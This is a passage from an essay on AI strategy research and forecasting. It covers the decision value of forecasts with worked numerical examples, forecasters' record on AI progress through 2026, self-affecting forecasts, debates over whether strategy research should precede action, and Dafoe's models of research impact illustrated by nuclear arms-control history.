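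Most forecasts only shift a probability. If s is the chance of short timelines, training has an expected score of 10(1 − s) and policy work has 6s + 4(1 − s), or 4 + 2s. The two are equal when s is 50%. If new evidence raises the funder's estimate of s from 60% to 80%, policy work remains the better choice. A smaller change, from 60% to 45%, would make training better, by 5.5 to 4.9.

The funder can also work out in advance what an imperfect study is worth. Suppose a study will report either "short" or "long", and is right 80% of the time whichever is true. A funder who follows it can expect a score of 6.4, so the study is worth 1.2, half as much as perfect foresight. A study that is right only 60% of the time would still improve the forecast, lowering the funder's expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.23, but the funder shouldn't pay for it because it can't lead to a better choice. If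 it reports "long", the chance of short timelines falls from 60% to 50%, where the two projects are tied, and if it reports "short", the funder does what it would have done anyway.

### Inventing a better option

A strategist might suggest a third project that places the trainees in government offices from their first week, so that they help with policy now and become experts later. Suppose this project would score 7 if timelines are short and 9 if they are long. Its expected score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8, slightly more than the funder could expect from the original two projects even with a perfect forecast of timelines.

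The new project also makes forecasts less valuable. With all three projects available, a perfect forecaster could raise the expected score only from 7.8 to 8.2. The slow training programme would become the best choice only if the chance of short timelines fell below 12.5%.

Forecasters usually take the options as given, while strategists also invent new ones. Inventing them is harder than the example suggests, because most new ideas are worse than the existing ones and a strategist can't look up scores like the 7 and the 9, which are themselves estimates of what would happen. As *Telling the Future* points out, anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting, so even a strategist who never states a probability relies on some. Writing the plan out as a story can make these forecasts explicit. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that most other proposals for handling very rapid AI progress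 remain abstract, and that nobody can tell whether they contain contradictions until someone works through at least one version in detail.

Forecasts can also reveal options, especially when they come with reasons. Knowing what would make a bad outcome more or less likely is more useful to a decision-maker than knowing only that it has a 30% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked its panel which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040. If many experts had named a shortage of some component, a strategist would have found something that a government might be able to control. Forecasting can help even when nobody uses the numbers. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) values scenario exercises partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected.

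### Conditional forecasts

The scores in the funder's table are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a stated action. They fall between forecasting and strategy. Like strategy, they concern an action someone could choose, but the forecaster only has to predict the results and doesn't have to say whether the action is a good idea.

Plan A contains a long series of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they would benefit. A reader can therefore accept the goal of an agreement with China and still doubt the forecast of how China would respond.

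A conditional forecast can be scored only if someone takes the action. If the funder chooses policy work, nobody will find out how well the training programme would have done. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same difficulty in prediction markets, which have to refund all bets if the condition isn't met. The forecasts that are scored are also a biased sample. Funders tend to choose the projects with the most promising forecasts, and some of those looked promising only because the forecaster was too hopeful.

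A conditional forecast may not give a strategist the answer they need, even when its condition is met. Suppose an official asks forecasters how likely a serious AI accident is next year if the leading companies agree to slow down, and how likely it is if they don't. Companies are more likely to agree when they have already seen alarming behaviour from their models, so the difference between the two forecasts may not show how much an agreement would change the risk.

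| State of the world | Chance of an agreement | Accident risk with an agreement | Accident risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming (20% likely) | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Calm (80% likely) | 10% | 2% | 4% |

An agreement lowers the risk in both states of the world. But two-thirds of agreements happen in the alarming state, so the correct conditional forecasts are a risk of about 21% with an agreement and about 6% without one. An official who read only those two figures might conclude that agreements cause accidents. To choose a policy, the official needs to know how their own action would change the risk. It would be 7.6% if they brought about an agreement regardless of the state of the world, and 13.2% if they prevented one.

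Forecasters can get closer to the causal answer by making separate estimates for the alarming and calm worlds, as the table does. Ten such yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but not for AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this approach with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. A funder with hundreds of similar applicants could similarly award a few grants by lottery, which would separate the effect of the grant from the reasons for giving it. Researchers can't run such an experiment on a treaty that governments will either sign once or not at all.

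### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He began with his own article from March 2025, then looked at the formal forecasts that he and others had given to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events). He also looked at separate surveys and company leaders' predictions.

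| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
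| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were far too low, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

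He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how test scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar amount of further progress may take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

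Even recent forecasts went out of date quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. That summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one in September.

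This record is bad, but it provides less independent evidence than the number of misses suggests. AI abilities tend to improve together, so one mistaken belief about the overall speed of progress could have caused most of the errors. Some forecasting experts therefore see a single large miss, of the kind even good forecasters sometimes make, and expect accuracy to return to normal. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. Someone who assumed that larger models would keep getting better would have forecast well in these years.

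Some forecasts were accurate and others were too high. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later raised their estimate of overall progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was a little too fast but still much closer than most forecasts.

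A more basic question is what these measures mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. He found that on real research work, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Forecasters could therefore have underestimated test scores while overestimating what those scores would mean in practice. But AI can still speed up research if it handles many short tasks, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it does. A strategist needs to know which measure a decision depends on before asking how well anyone predicted it.

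### Which decisions the errors would have changed

The size of a forecasting error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Suppose the invented funder had put the chance of short timelines at 40% when the evidence supported 60%. It would have chosen the training programme and lost 1.2 points of expected value. If it had said 60% when the evidence supported 90%, the error would have been larger but harmless, because policy work was the right choice at both probabilities.

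The revenue forecast was probably of this harmless kind, since few plans for making AI safer depend on whether two companies reach $90 billion in July or in December. Errors about when AI will be able to do research matter more. Someone who takes the experts' middle estimate of 2050 seriously has good reason to fund doctorates and build up university departments, while someone who expects AI to take over most research in 2027 has more reason to fund tests that engineers can finish this winter. People dispute how often forecasts have influenced grants, but they could influence a choice like this one.

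The AI Futures Project's own forecast dates show how unstable such a choice could be. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August. After METR's report on Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in their most aggressive model, less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%. All the forecasters now expected AI to replace human researchers at a leading company during 2027.

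They responded by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Plan A had already recommended such an agreement in July, when they still expected more time. The new forecast mostly changed how soon they wanted companies and governments to act. It would have changed much more for someone whose plan relied on having until 2030.

In November 2026 the blogger Zvi drew a similar lesson in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that a plan is bad if it assumes we have until after 2027, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He wanted something like the funder's third project, which does well whether timelines are short or long. Such a project may not exist yet for the largest question, since Zvi had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go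 well if companies built it in 2027.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because people can read it and act on it. *AI 2027* reached some of the people whose behaviour it predicted. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and was worried, according to the Croatian news site tportal (*Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*). His remark is not evidence that the scenario changed any decision in the White House.

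A forecast about AI can help prevent or bring about what it predicts. If officials read a forecast of a disastrous AI race and arrange a slowdown, the disaster may never happen. If a company reads that its rivals will soon have superhuman AI, it may cut back on testing to keep up, which makes the race more dangerous.

In the self-defeating case, the most accurate forecast may not do the most good. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the risk of a disaster is 40% if nobody expects one, and that people take more care the higher the risk they hear about:

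actual risk = 40% − 0.5 × stated risk.

Suppose people react to a forecast of some risk, so that the actual risk is 40% minus half the announced figure. A forecaster who wants to be accurate has to announce about 26.7%, because the actual risk will then also be about 26.7%. Announcing 40% instead would bring the actual risk down to 20%, making the forecast much less accurate but the world safer.

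This doesn't mean forecasters should exaggerate. By this formula, announcing 80% would remove the risk completely, but people who caught a forecaster inflating one number would pay less attention to the next. Exaggeration also makes it hard to tell a forecast from a campaign. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he particularly worries about very accurate forecasting systems owned by large companies. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *View* that the goal of Plan A was careful analysis rather than persuasion. According to tportal, he also hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate when an American president starts to panic about AI. These aims are compatible as long as the hope of influencing people doesn't affect the numbers.

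Forecasters can honestly avoid this problem by making their forecasts conditional. The colleague could say that the risk is 40% if nobody acts and 20% if companies take certain precautions, and both statements could be true. The AI Futures Project also attaches conditions to its dates. Its August forecasts assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically possible, and its November ones assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies do slow down, a later date won't count against the forecast. But people need to agree in advance on what counts as a substantial slowdown. Anthropic has already delayed one model by six weeks, and a forecaster who hadn't said whether a delay like that was substantial could later use it to excuse a date that was wrong for other reasons.

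## Whether strategy should come before other work

The invented funder could choose between projects because each one had a score. Real funders often can't tell whether a project would help or do harm. Some researchers have concluded that people worried about advanced AI should put strategy research first and hold off on most other work until they better understand its effects.

### The argument

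The 2019 paper that separated strategy from values and tactics gives the fullest version of this argument. It covers existential risk in general, with AI as one of its main examples, and depends on five claims:

- People agree well enough on the final goal, and further thought is unlikely to change it much.
- They don't know which actions would serve that goal, which would make no difference and which would do harm.
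- Research can reduce this ignorance at a reasonable cost.
- Acting in ignorance could do damage that is hard to undo.
- There will be time to use what the research finds.

If research couldn't reduce the ignorance, for example, people who waited for it would lose time and gain nothing.

The paper's goal is a state it calls "strategic clarity". People who had it would know who the important actors are, what those actors can do, how the future might develop as a result, and which sequences of actions are best. They would also know that they hadn't missed anything important. That is a very high standard, and one reader asked for an example of a field that had met it. In practice, the paper uses the standard to measure how far a field is from strategic clarity.

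The Future of Humanity Institute manager who wrote about disentanglement had already concluded in 2017 that most policy work had to wait, because nobody knew whether governments should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers pay for accidents that weren't their fault. The manager thought only three or four recommendations were safe to make: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, avoid an arms race, and perhaps pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. A reviewer questioned the last of these, pointing out that a big new project could leak information and politicise the issue, and that governments might do better to subsidise developers who accept inspections. The manager advised most people drawn to the field to gain skills and influential jobs in the meantime, so that they could move quickly once strategists had found a direction. The post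 is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without a reason, so it is better evidence of what people in the field believed in 2017 than of what its author believes today.

Muehlhauser made a similar diagnosis in 2021 from a funder's perspective. Besides the lack of clarity about which goals to pursue, he named two other obstacles to making good grants in AI governance. Few people shared his concern for the very long term, and it was hard to design research projects that would provide clarity when done by people without that concern. The obstacles reinforce one another, because the people needed to work out which goals to pursue are scarce.

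### Where one more researcher adds most

Putting strategy first doesn't mean everyone should work on it. The 2019 paper proposed a model in which the total value of each level of research follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Early progress is slow partly because researchers don't know enough about the level above. If a city hasn't decided whether it wants fewer road deaths or shorter journeys, its traffic researchers will probably study some of the wrong roads. The questions are also vague and hard to separate, and a clearer goal wouldn't fix that. In the middle phase, researchers can tell which questions are irrelevant, and each good study leads to several more. Progress slows again when they have answered the big questions or found that they can't. By then, the level below has usually become more promising.

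The paper gives no numbers, but a logistic curve can illustrate the model. Let complete success at one level of research be worth 100 points, and let the value after n researcher-years be

V = 100/(1 + e^(−(n − 30)/5)).

| Researcher-years so far | Value so far | Value added by the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 30 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 10.1 |

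Suppose values research has had 40 researcher-years, strategy 20 and tactics 10. Ten more researcher-years would add about 10 points in values, 38 in strategy or 10 in tactics, so they should go to strategy. Once strategy has also had 40, further work on it would add no more than work on tactics, which will have become easier because there is a plan to carry out.

The paper turns this into a rule of thumb: work "at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". The rule is ambiguous in the paper's example, where values research is the highest level that would still benefit from more work, but strategy would benefit most. The paper recommends focusing on strategy, while having some philosophers work on values and some people try out tactics. Tactical work can clear up some strategic questions, and people trained in tactics can respond faster once there is a strategy.

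However, a funder doesn't know the curve in advance. In the table, the first ten researcher-years produce less than two points, and a subject in which nobody could ever learn anything would look much the same at that stage. The funder should stop funding a subject like that but spend more on the one in the table. The model therefore can't show that strategy research is worth funding unless someone separately judges whether its questions can be answered.

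### Whether the goal is settled

People with different values can share the goal of reducing existential risk, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but it is less clear what counts as extinction in edge cases. In an online exchange around the end of 2025, a critic of strategy research asked whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had moved their minds onto computers or altered their genes so far that they were no longer human in the usual sense. The critic thought most of what matters might depend on such cases. A researcher defending strategy work replied that in the traditional stories about AI risk everyone simply dies, and that if AI goes well, people who want to keep their bodies will probably be able to.

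That reply is good enough for many decisions, because a safety test that prevents mass death is worth having on any definition of extinction. The reply helps less with "lock-in", where one set of values gains permanent control of the future. The critic expected the outcome to be neither clearly lock-in nor clearly its absence, and the defender agreed that the concept needed work. This matters to a strategist deciding whether several countries should have the strongest AI. Spreading it widely might make lock-in less likely but a fatal accident more likely, and nobody can weigh these risks without knowing what counts as lock-in and how bad it would be.

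### How much people disagree about what helps

Muehlhauser based his view on hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little and disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps only because there were more of them.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a survey on intermediate goals. In October and November 2022, a think tank sent it to 229 people whom it considered knowledgeable about AI governance with the very long term in mind, and 107 (47%) replied. The think tank provides the summary of results only on request and asks readers to follow its rules on sharing the contents. One reader was struck by how many possible goals it listed. The survey closed before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. One of the people behind it later wrote that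 ChatGPT and other events had opened new opportunities for policy, so the list could seem to have odd gaps. The survey is a better guide to the range of goals people were considering in 2022 than to what they would support in 2026.

People may object to an intermediate goal because they think it would do harm or because they think it wouldn't matter much. A reader told Muehlhauser that good intermediate goals weren't so hard to find, and suggested making sure that the officials who would have to decide about AI in a crisis were well prepared. Muehlhauser answered that people disagreed even about goals of this kind, though in some cases they were less worried about harm than doubtful that the goals mattered much. Such doubts are a weaker reason to put strategy first, because pursuing an unimportant goal wastes money but doesn't do the lasting damage that would justify holding back.

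In the mid-2020s, people still disagreed about what was holding the field back. Charbel Raphael, a co-founder of the training programme ML4Good, titled one post "The current bottleneck is political will, not research". Another campaigner argued that the field needed far more political advertising, because research doesn't by itself persuade anyone with power over AI developers. In *ricraz's Shortform*, ricraz took nearly the opposite view. After giving away about $460,000 in 2025, mostly from selling OpenAI shares, ricraz had come to think less of public outreach and was uninterested in almost all the AI governance projects that others were funding.

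One side of a disagreement may be right, so disagreement doesn't prove that everyone is ignorant. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy didn't need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, but he took their disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to settle.

### Whether research can settle it

Research has changed priorities before. The 2019 paper's best examples are the separate discoveries that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) might threaten human survival. Without these discoveries, people who wanted to protect humanity's future would have worked on something else.

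A careers guide by AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses, lists four more recent successes. Khan's research centre showed that the chip supply chain gave governments a way to control AI. Open Philanthropy's work on timelines made a plausible case that transformative AI would arrive this century. Other researchers persuaded many people to take seriously that AI might advance gradually, and a fourth group wrote detailed proposals for governing it. According to an expert cited in the guide, organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on big questions of AI strategy. The guide concludes that such research is "a little tractable".

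These successes support the argument less than they seem to. Only the governance proposals are plans, and the rest counts as "informing" research in the five-class scheme. The successes show that researchers can learn facts that strategists need, but they are weaker evidence that researchers can then work out what to do.

Muehlhauser was less hopeful, because he and several others had spent years trying to work out which goals to pursue and he wasn't sure they were much clearer at the end. A reader objected that almost nobody seemed to have tried, since the usual techniques of long-range planning rarely appeared in published work, such as mapping several futures and testing policies against each. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work existed in private, but had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions.

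One commenter on the 2019 paper thought that researchers had already found nearly all the crucial considerations they could reliably find by thinking. The commenter believed that others probably existed, but expected the most useful remaining work to look like executives arguing about a company's strategy, not like Newton discovering the laws of motion. The commenter invited the researchers behind the paper to prove this wrong by producing something valuable within a few years.

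A post from November 2025, *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, is some evidence that ideas of this kind were not exhausted. It argues that company leaders will hold a system back while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving the problems they understand may therefore bring the system's release forward while problems they don't notice remain, in which case some respectable safety research does harm. The forum moderator who featured the post called this a "simple and obvious argument that I have never heard before". But the post doesn't settle which problems leaders will overlook, so researchers still have to work that out.

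### Whether society is too chaotic

Some questions may have no answer that research could find in advance. The 2025 exchange was mostly about whether strategy researchers have the right concepts. The critic wanted fewer people to recommend priorities and more to develop theories as deep as those of physics. Good theories stay useful after surprises. Engineers could keep using almost all of Newton's practical results after Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time. But a strategic argument may fail because of one point that nobody had considered. The critic gave two possible examples: that the AI safety movement may have sped up the development of dangerous AI, and that work on AI governance may have turned the American administration against it.

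The defender didn't think poor concepts were the main reason for such mistakes, and suggested that politics and society might be chaotic, so that small accidents have large effects. In that case, strategy research alone couldn't show whether an action would do good or harm, and researchers might need to run many simulations of whole societies. The critic replied that everything looks chaotic until people understand it, as the movements of the planets did before Kepler, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The defender answered that some things really are chaotic but agreed that it was unclear how much of society is.

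Chaos would be a serious obstacle because tiny errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose the errors in a description of a political situation double every month. Making them ten times smaller then adds only log₂10, or about 3.3, months of useful prediction. Making them a hundred times smaller adds about 6.6 months, but a strategist usually wants to know the effects of a law several years later.

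Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Similarly, researchers may never be able to predict whether one open letter will turn a president against AI safety, but they have a better chance of finding out whether companies test their models more thoroughly when they must wait for an inspection. A strategist can therefore prefer plans that depend on general patterns rather than single events.

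The defender also pointed out that a decision may not need deep understanding. Someone might need an excellent theory to be 90% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a much lower probability is enough to justify safety work. This is a good answer when the action clearly reduces the risk and the only doubt is how large the risk is, but not when people can't tell whether the action would reduce the risk or increase it.

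### What people can learn only by acting

A reader of the 2017 post who worked in medicine wrote that if ten clever outsiders theorised about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience could refute their conclusions in minutes. Governments and AI companies are also complicated organisations, so people may learn more about them by working inside them, even on something minor, than by reasoning about them from outside.

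According to the 2019 paper, the only way to find out how open politicians are to talk of existential risk is to approach some, but a clumsy approach could put those politicians off for years. In the discussion that followed, a co-author narrowed the warning to attempts to change things without understanding them. The co-author said that working in government, or interviewing people who do, is valuable and seems fairly safe as long as nobody tries to make big changes.

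How dangerous it is to act before doing strategy research depends largely on whether people can contain a mistake. If a new AI law is equally likely to do 10 points of good or 10 points of harm, passing it immediately has an expected value of zero.

| What the government does first | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commissions a study that is right 60% of the time | 1.0 |
| Tries the law in one city, where any harm stays small | 5.0 |
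| Tries the law in one city, but any harm spreads everywhere | 0.5 |

If the government follows the study, it passes the law half the time and gains an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points when it does, so the study is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The trial does 1 point of good or harm and reveals whether the law is good or bad, so it is worth 0.5 × (1 + 10) − 0.5 × 1 = 5 points. If a trial of a bad law does the full 10 points of harm, the trial's value falls to 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 points, and the study becomes the better choice.

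The argument for putting strategy first is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous method or starting an arms race. It is weaker for a rule that one company tries for six months, because the company can drop it. Strategists can help by working out which actions are reversible, since that isn't always obvious beforehand.

### The damage from acting and from waiting

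The 2017 post warned that early choices are hard to reverse. Few politicians will support a law that does the opposite of one the same people persuaded them to pass a year earlier. Strategy research seemed safer because somebody has to turn its general conclusions into action, which leaves time to notice errors.

But choosing to wait can also have lasting effects. klevanoff argued this best, in a comment on the 2017 post (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). If early decisions shape later ones, people who stay silent leave those decisions to others, most of whom care less about safety. The first people to advise a government also tend to gain lasting influence and shape how officials think about the subject. An official who first hears of AI as a safety problem may treat it differently from one who first hears of it as a weapon. China had published a national AI strategy a few months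 earlier, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programmes. klevanoff concluded that governments would make policy anyway, and that waiting would make it worse.

A similar dispute followed the 2019 paper. One commenter argued that any large change to a complex system should count as harmful until there is reason to think otherwise. Another replied that doubts about distant consequences apply equally to doing nothing. The first commenter then asked only that people have a model of the system that predicts at least something before they try to change it. Many actions could meet that requirement long before the field reached full strategic clarity.

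The 2019 paper also makes an exception for emergencies. If a government is about to pass a bad law that will be hard to repeal, and nobody can persuade it to wait, strategists may have to propose an alternative they are unsure about. By late 2026 this exception applied to many cases. For example, the AI companies' accord with the American administration set a year-end deadline for hiring an auditor, so anyone with views about auditors had to offer them immediately.

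### How strategy research can do harm

The 2019 paper lists three ways strategy research could do harm. The most obvious is that it could waste people's time and money that could have achieved something elsewhere. Even after a project ends, its effects are difficult to trace.

Research can also spread dangerous information. Someone who looks for ways humanity could destroy itself may find a new one, and publishing it could give a reckless person the idea. Publishing a plan can help people who want to stop it, so the paper advises researchers not to say publicly that their aims conflict with someone else's unless the other side already knows.

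Some readers thought the paper greatly understated this danger. One was particularly worried about drawing attention to threats that people had ignored, but declined to give details because the discussion was public. That may have been prudent, but it meant other readers could not check the claim. Another thought researchers should work on strategy in private and publish only the results that prove safe. At the time, people at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were reportedly already discussing much of their strategy in unpublished documents.

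Keeping research private also has drawbacks, however. Small groups that mostly read one another's drafts can share a blind spot, and outsiders may repeat existing work. Several commenters preferred a compromise in which teams work independently but exchange some findings. Muehlhauser described private work that convinced only sympathetic readers, and the compromise would also help with this problem because critics would see the arguments earlier.

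The remaining danger is confusion. Bad research makes good research harder to find, and researchers who exaggerate how little anyone knows may discourage careful people while careless people carry on. For example, five careful groups and five careless ones might be drafting AI laws, where each careful draft has a 10% chance of doing serious harm and each careless draft has a 40% chance. If a government picks a draft at random, the chance of serious harm is 25%. If the careful groups wait for strategic clarity and the careless ones don't, it rises to 40%, even though waiting makes each careful group less likely to cause harm itself.

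This is a serious problem for the argument because it applies even if the strategists are right about uncertainty. Warnings that most actions might backfire are read mostly by people who already worry about doing harm. One remedy is to give more specific advice, such as saying that nobody yet knows whether a national AI laboratory would help, but that there is no reason to delay a law protecting employees who report dangerous practices.

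### Whether there is time to use the answers

The 2019 paper acknowledges that strategy research takes time to produce useful results, and that the case for acting on today's best guess grows stronger as human-level AI becomes more likely to arrive soon. It still does not assume that time is short, because hurried measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance or building up a research field too quickly, often do harm later. Slow plans might also be worth more than quick ones, even after allowing for the chance that they would come too late.

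That reply depends on how large the chance is. If a plan that takes ten years is worth 10 points and a quick measure is worth 2, the slow plan is better if there is more than a 20% chance of having the ten years. Many people would have accepted in 2019 that the chance was that high. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, in which AI replaces human researchers at a leading company during 2027, may not. Short timelines count against slow plans more than against strategy research, since a strategist can also spend two weeks comparing things to do this winter. Some people argue that short timelines leave little time for any research. Dafoe doubted the value of plans written years ahead even when there is time.

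Muehlhauser suggested a way to prepare without a plan. He thought the most important decisions might fall within a period of two to 15 years, most likely starting between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. Before then, people could earn credibility in governments and AI companies while learning how they work. This is good advice for someone who has a decade to build a career, but for a student who graduates in 2027, it depends on the same uncertain dates as the slow plan.

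### Clarity, consensus or coherence

A researcher who mapped views in AI governance asked whether strategic clarity is what the field needs most. A group has clarity if it can explain the problem and how its own actions would help. A community has consensus if nearly everyone in it accepts the same explanation, and coherence if its members' actions don't disastrously undermine one another.

A community can be coherent without consensus. One group might expect America and China to sign a treaty, and design devices for inspecting data centres. Another might expect no treaty, and help American companies protect their models from theft. Each could have a clear plan, and both could succeed. Their work would conflict only if the second group persuaded companies to bar all outsiders, including inspectors, from their data centres.

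The researcher left open whether consensus would be desirable. It would end some disputes, but a mixture of plans offers protection if one of them is wrong. If three plans each have a 30% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real advantage would be smaller because the plans would compete for people and money, and one wrong belief about AI could cause all three to fail.

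If coherence is enough, the field can act much sooner than the 2017 post supposed. Each group needs a sound account of its own plan, and someone has to check whether the plans conflict. But the field may lack even coherence. According to Byrnes, nearly everyone working on safe AI thinks many of the others would make matters worse if they succeeded.

More recent evidence suggests that some groups have become clearer about strategy, while the community as a whole remains divided. In November 2025, a commenter on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* wrote that research on planning was the most valuable kind because people had "very poor agreement" about which other research to do. One question that divided Muehlhauser's colleagues in 2021 was whether AI should progress faster or slower. Public positions have since moved towards an answer, with the four largest AI laboratories endorsing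 a slower pace in September 2026. Strategy research may have contributed to that, but so may the alarming behaviour of the companies' own models. Readers of Plan A still disagree about what governments should restrict.

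## Whether strategy research and forecasting change decisions

Many researchers had recommended slowing AI development before the laboratories endorsed the idea, but nobody can say how much the research influenced that endorsement. Funders face this problem with most strategy research and forecasting. They can easily count papers and readers, but it is much harder to find out whether the work changed anyone's decisions.

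### Two accounts of how research has effects

Dafoe described the effects of research in two stages. Researchers first produce assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights, or advisers whom decision-makers already trust. Later, someone such as a general, a chief executive or an AI engineer draws on those assets to make an important decision.

Under what he called the product model, the written answer is what matters. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether to restrict sales of a chip. A researcher writes 40 pages, the minister reads the summary, and the ministry changes the rule. Under the field-building model, research matters mainly for what researchers gain by doing it. The 40 pages may go unread, but the researcher now understands the chip industry and has met the officials who license exports. Three years later, when a crisis leaves no time to commission a study, one of those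 officials phones her for advice.

In 2020, Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. He based this on judgement, without counting decisions or following careers. He expected the written product's share to rise as particular governance problems became urgent and needed a written solution, such as the constitution of a new institution. By that reasoning, the 80% should have fallen by late 2026, when companies and governments are negotiating agreements.

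The two models often lead to the same grants. Dafoe thought that even a funder who mainly wants to build a field may do best by rewarding good written research. A careless report probably teaches its author little and earns her no trust. Governments fund basic science in a similar way, choosing projects on their merits but justifying the spending by the trained people and new businesses that follow.

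The models differ more when a funder evaluates a past grant. Under the product model, a report that nobody used is a failure. A defender of field-building can always reply that the report's author learned a lot, but that reply is meaningful only if somebody checks whether the author later advised anyone and whether those people listened.

### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example comes from governments' attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their effect on world politics. He helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee that the world would need some form of global control to avoid a catastrophically dangerous arms race.

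In 1945 and 1946, however, the outcome depended on details that nobody could have planned for in 1913. The United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over Eastern Europe as well as the bomb. Spies were at work, the United Nations' rules were new, and businesses wanted nuclear energy. The most serious proposal for control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly stopped it. Bernard Baruch then presented the American position to the United Nations and, in Dafoe's view, distorted the plan and argued for it badly.

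He concluded from this that people who want to help at such a moment need experts in many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the negotiation and whom powerful people will allow to take part. He predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that writing one would be good preparation.

The history supports the first half of this conclusion well. A negotiator can know that the world needs global control without knowing what to offer Stalin. The history is weaker evidence that trusted experts would have made the difference, because some were already involved and the attempt still failed. Trust also gave Groves his influence. He convinced American decision-makers that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, and they could hardly check this because he controlled the information about nuclear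 weapons and supplies. Measuring success by the number of experts close to power would have counted his influence in favor of the approach.

Written work also mattered more in this story than the field-building model suggests. Wells influenced Szilard through his writing, and the negotiations began from a report. One example cannot support a figure as precise as 80%, particularly when the person giving it ran a programme that trained AI governance researchers.

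### The dispute over money for forecasting

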